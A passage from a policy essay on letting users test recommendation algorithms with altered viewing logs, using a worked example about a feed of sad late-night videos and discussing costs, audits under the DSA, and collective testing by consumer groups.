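Stewart proposes giving people more access when more is at stake. People could fully test decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and could test decisions about insurance or content moderation in a more limited way or through a representative. Recommendations are in the lowest tier because their effects are less serious and easier to reverse, so companies would publish only aggregate information about them.

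That is right for most recommendations, since a dull song doesn't warrant 50 queries. But months of depressing videos on sleepless nights are neither trivial nor easy to reverse, so Stewart's principle supports moving such patterns up a tier. A user could qualify by showing from her viewing history that a theme bearing on her health had filled much of her feed for, say, a month.

Suppose the woman qualified. With her log unchanged, the test copy recommends 100 videos, of which 40 are sad. She removes the entry for the forty minutes when she was asleep, and the number of sad videos falls to 25. She then restores the entry, moves the session from 1 a.m. to noon, and gets 22 sad videos. She would now know that the disputed entry and the hour both affect her recommendations, which is a much more useful explanation of the evidence than "You watched similar videos". It should be enough to start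 a review.

The test wouldn't show her how the recommendations act on her, because an altered log can't capture their effect on her mood. It would also reveal little about the system's objective, though she could find out whether liking a cooking video changes the list of recommendations less than watching a sad video to the end.

Feeds would also need different rules from job applications. A feed has no line between rejection and acceptance like the one Maria's score crosses, so a regulator would have to decide how large a change in the mix justifies a review. Some recommendations vary by chance, so she should use a few queries to rerun the unaltered log and see how much the number of sad videos changes on its own. The company would have to keep old versions of its model and of the pool of candidate videos, which is a much bigger task than storing a hiring model. A list of 100 videos covers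 only part of an evening, so it wouldn't show how a small bias grows over months as she keeps responding to what she sees.

Showing only each theme's share, rather than the individual videos, would make it harder for spammers to learn from the answers. It would still give her what she needs, since her complaint is about the mix of themes.

### Who pays, who checks and who asks

Stewart expects few people to use such a right. About 4% of Americans with active credit dispute their records each year, and companies receive two to five requests for personal data per 1,000 people in the EU. A platform with 45 million EU users would receive 90,000 to 225,000 requests a year at the EU rate. Stewart puts the cost of answering a data request at €15 to €50, so the total would be about €1.4 million to €11 million a year. Tests of a feed would probably cost more because of the stored versions. Restricting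 tests to serious patterns would reduce their number. A platform of this size could afford them, but a small one might not be able to.

A company could also cheat by making its test copy behave better than its real feed, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests and penalise companies that treat test queries differently. The yearly audits under Article 37 could include the same check, but the platform pays the auditor. To protect auditors' independence, the DSA forbids fees that depend on the result, bars firms that have recently done certain other work for the platform, and limits how long one firm can stay. An auditor still has an interest in being hired again the next year, so it would be safer for the regulator to choose the firm and charge the platform, much as the Commission already charges very large platforms for supervising them.

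Most users would need help with their queries. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows everything about her own life but not which part matters. A doctor knows what to ask, and Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could offer similar guidance to people who want to contest a decision. Stewart points to fair housing tests in the United States, which trained testers carry out on behalf of people looking for a home.

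Consumer groups could provide this help and take legal routes that an individual would struggle to use alone. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and EU law allows qualified consumer organisations to bring collective actions over breaches of the DSA. Suppose 500 members of a group each removed their late-night viewing from a test log, and the share of sad videos fell for 400 of them. The company could dismiss one result as a quirk of one person's history, but 400 would be evidence of a rule linking late-night viewing to sad videos. People with bad feeds are more likely to join, so the group would have to watch for bias in its sample. It would also still need members to supply facts that no log contains, such as who was asleep.
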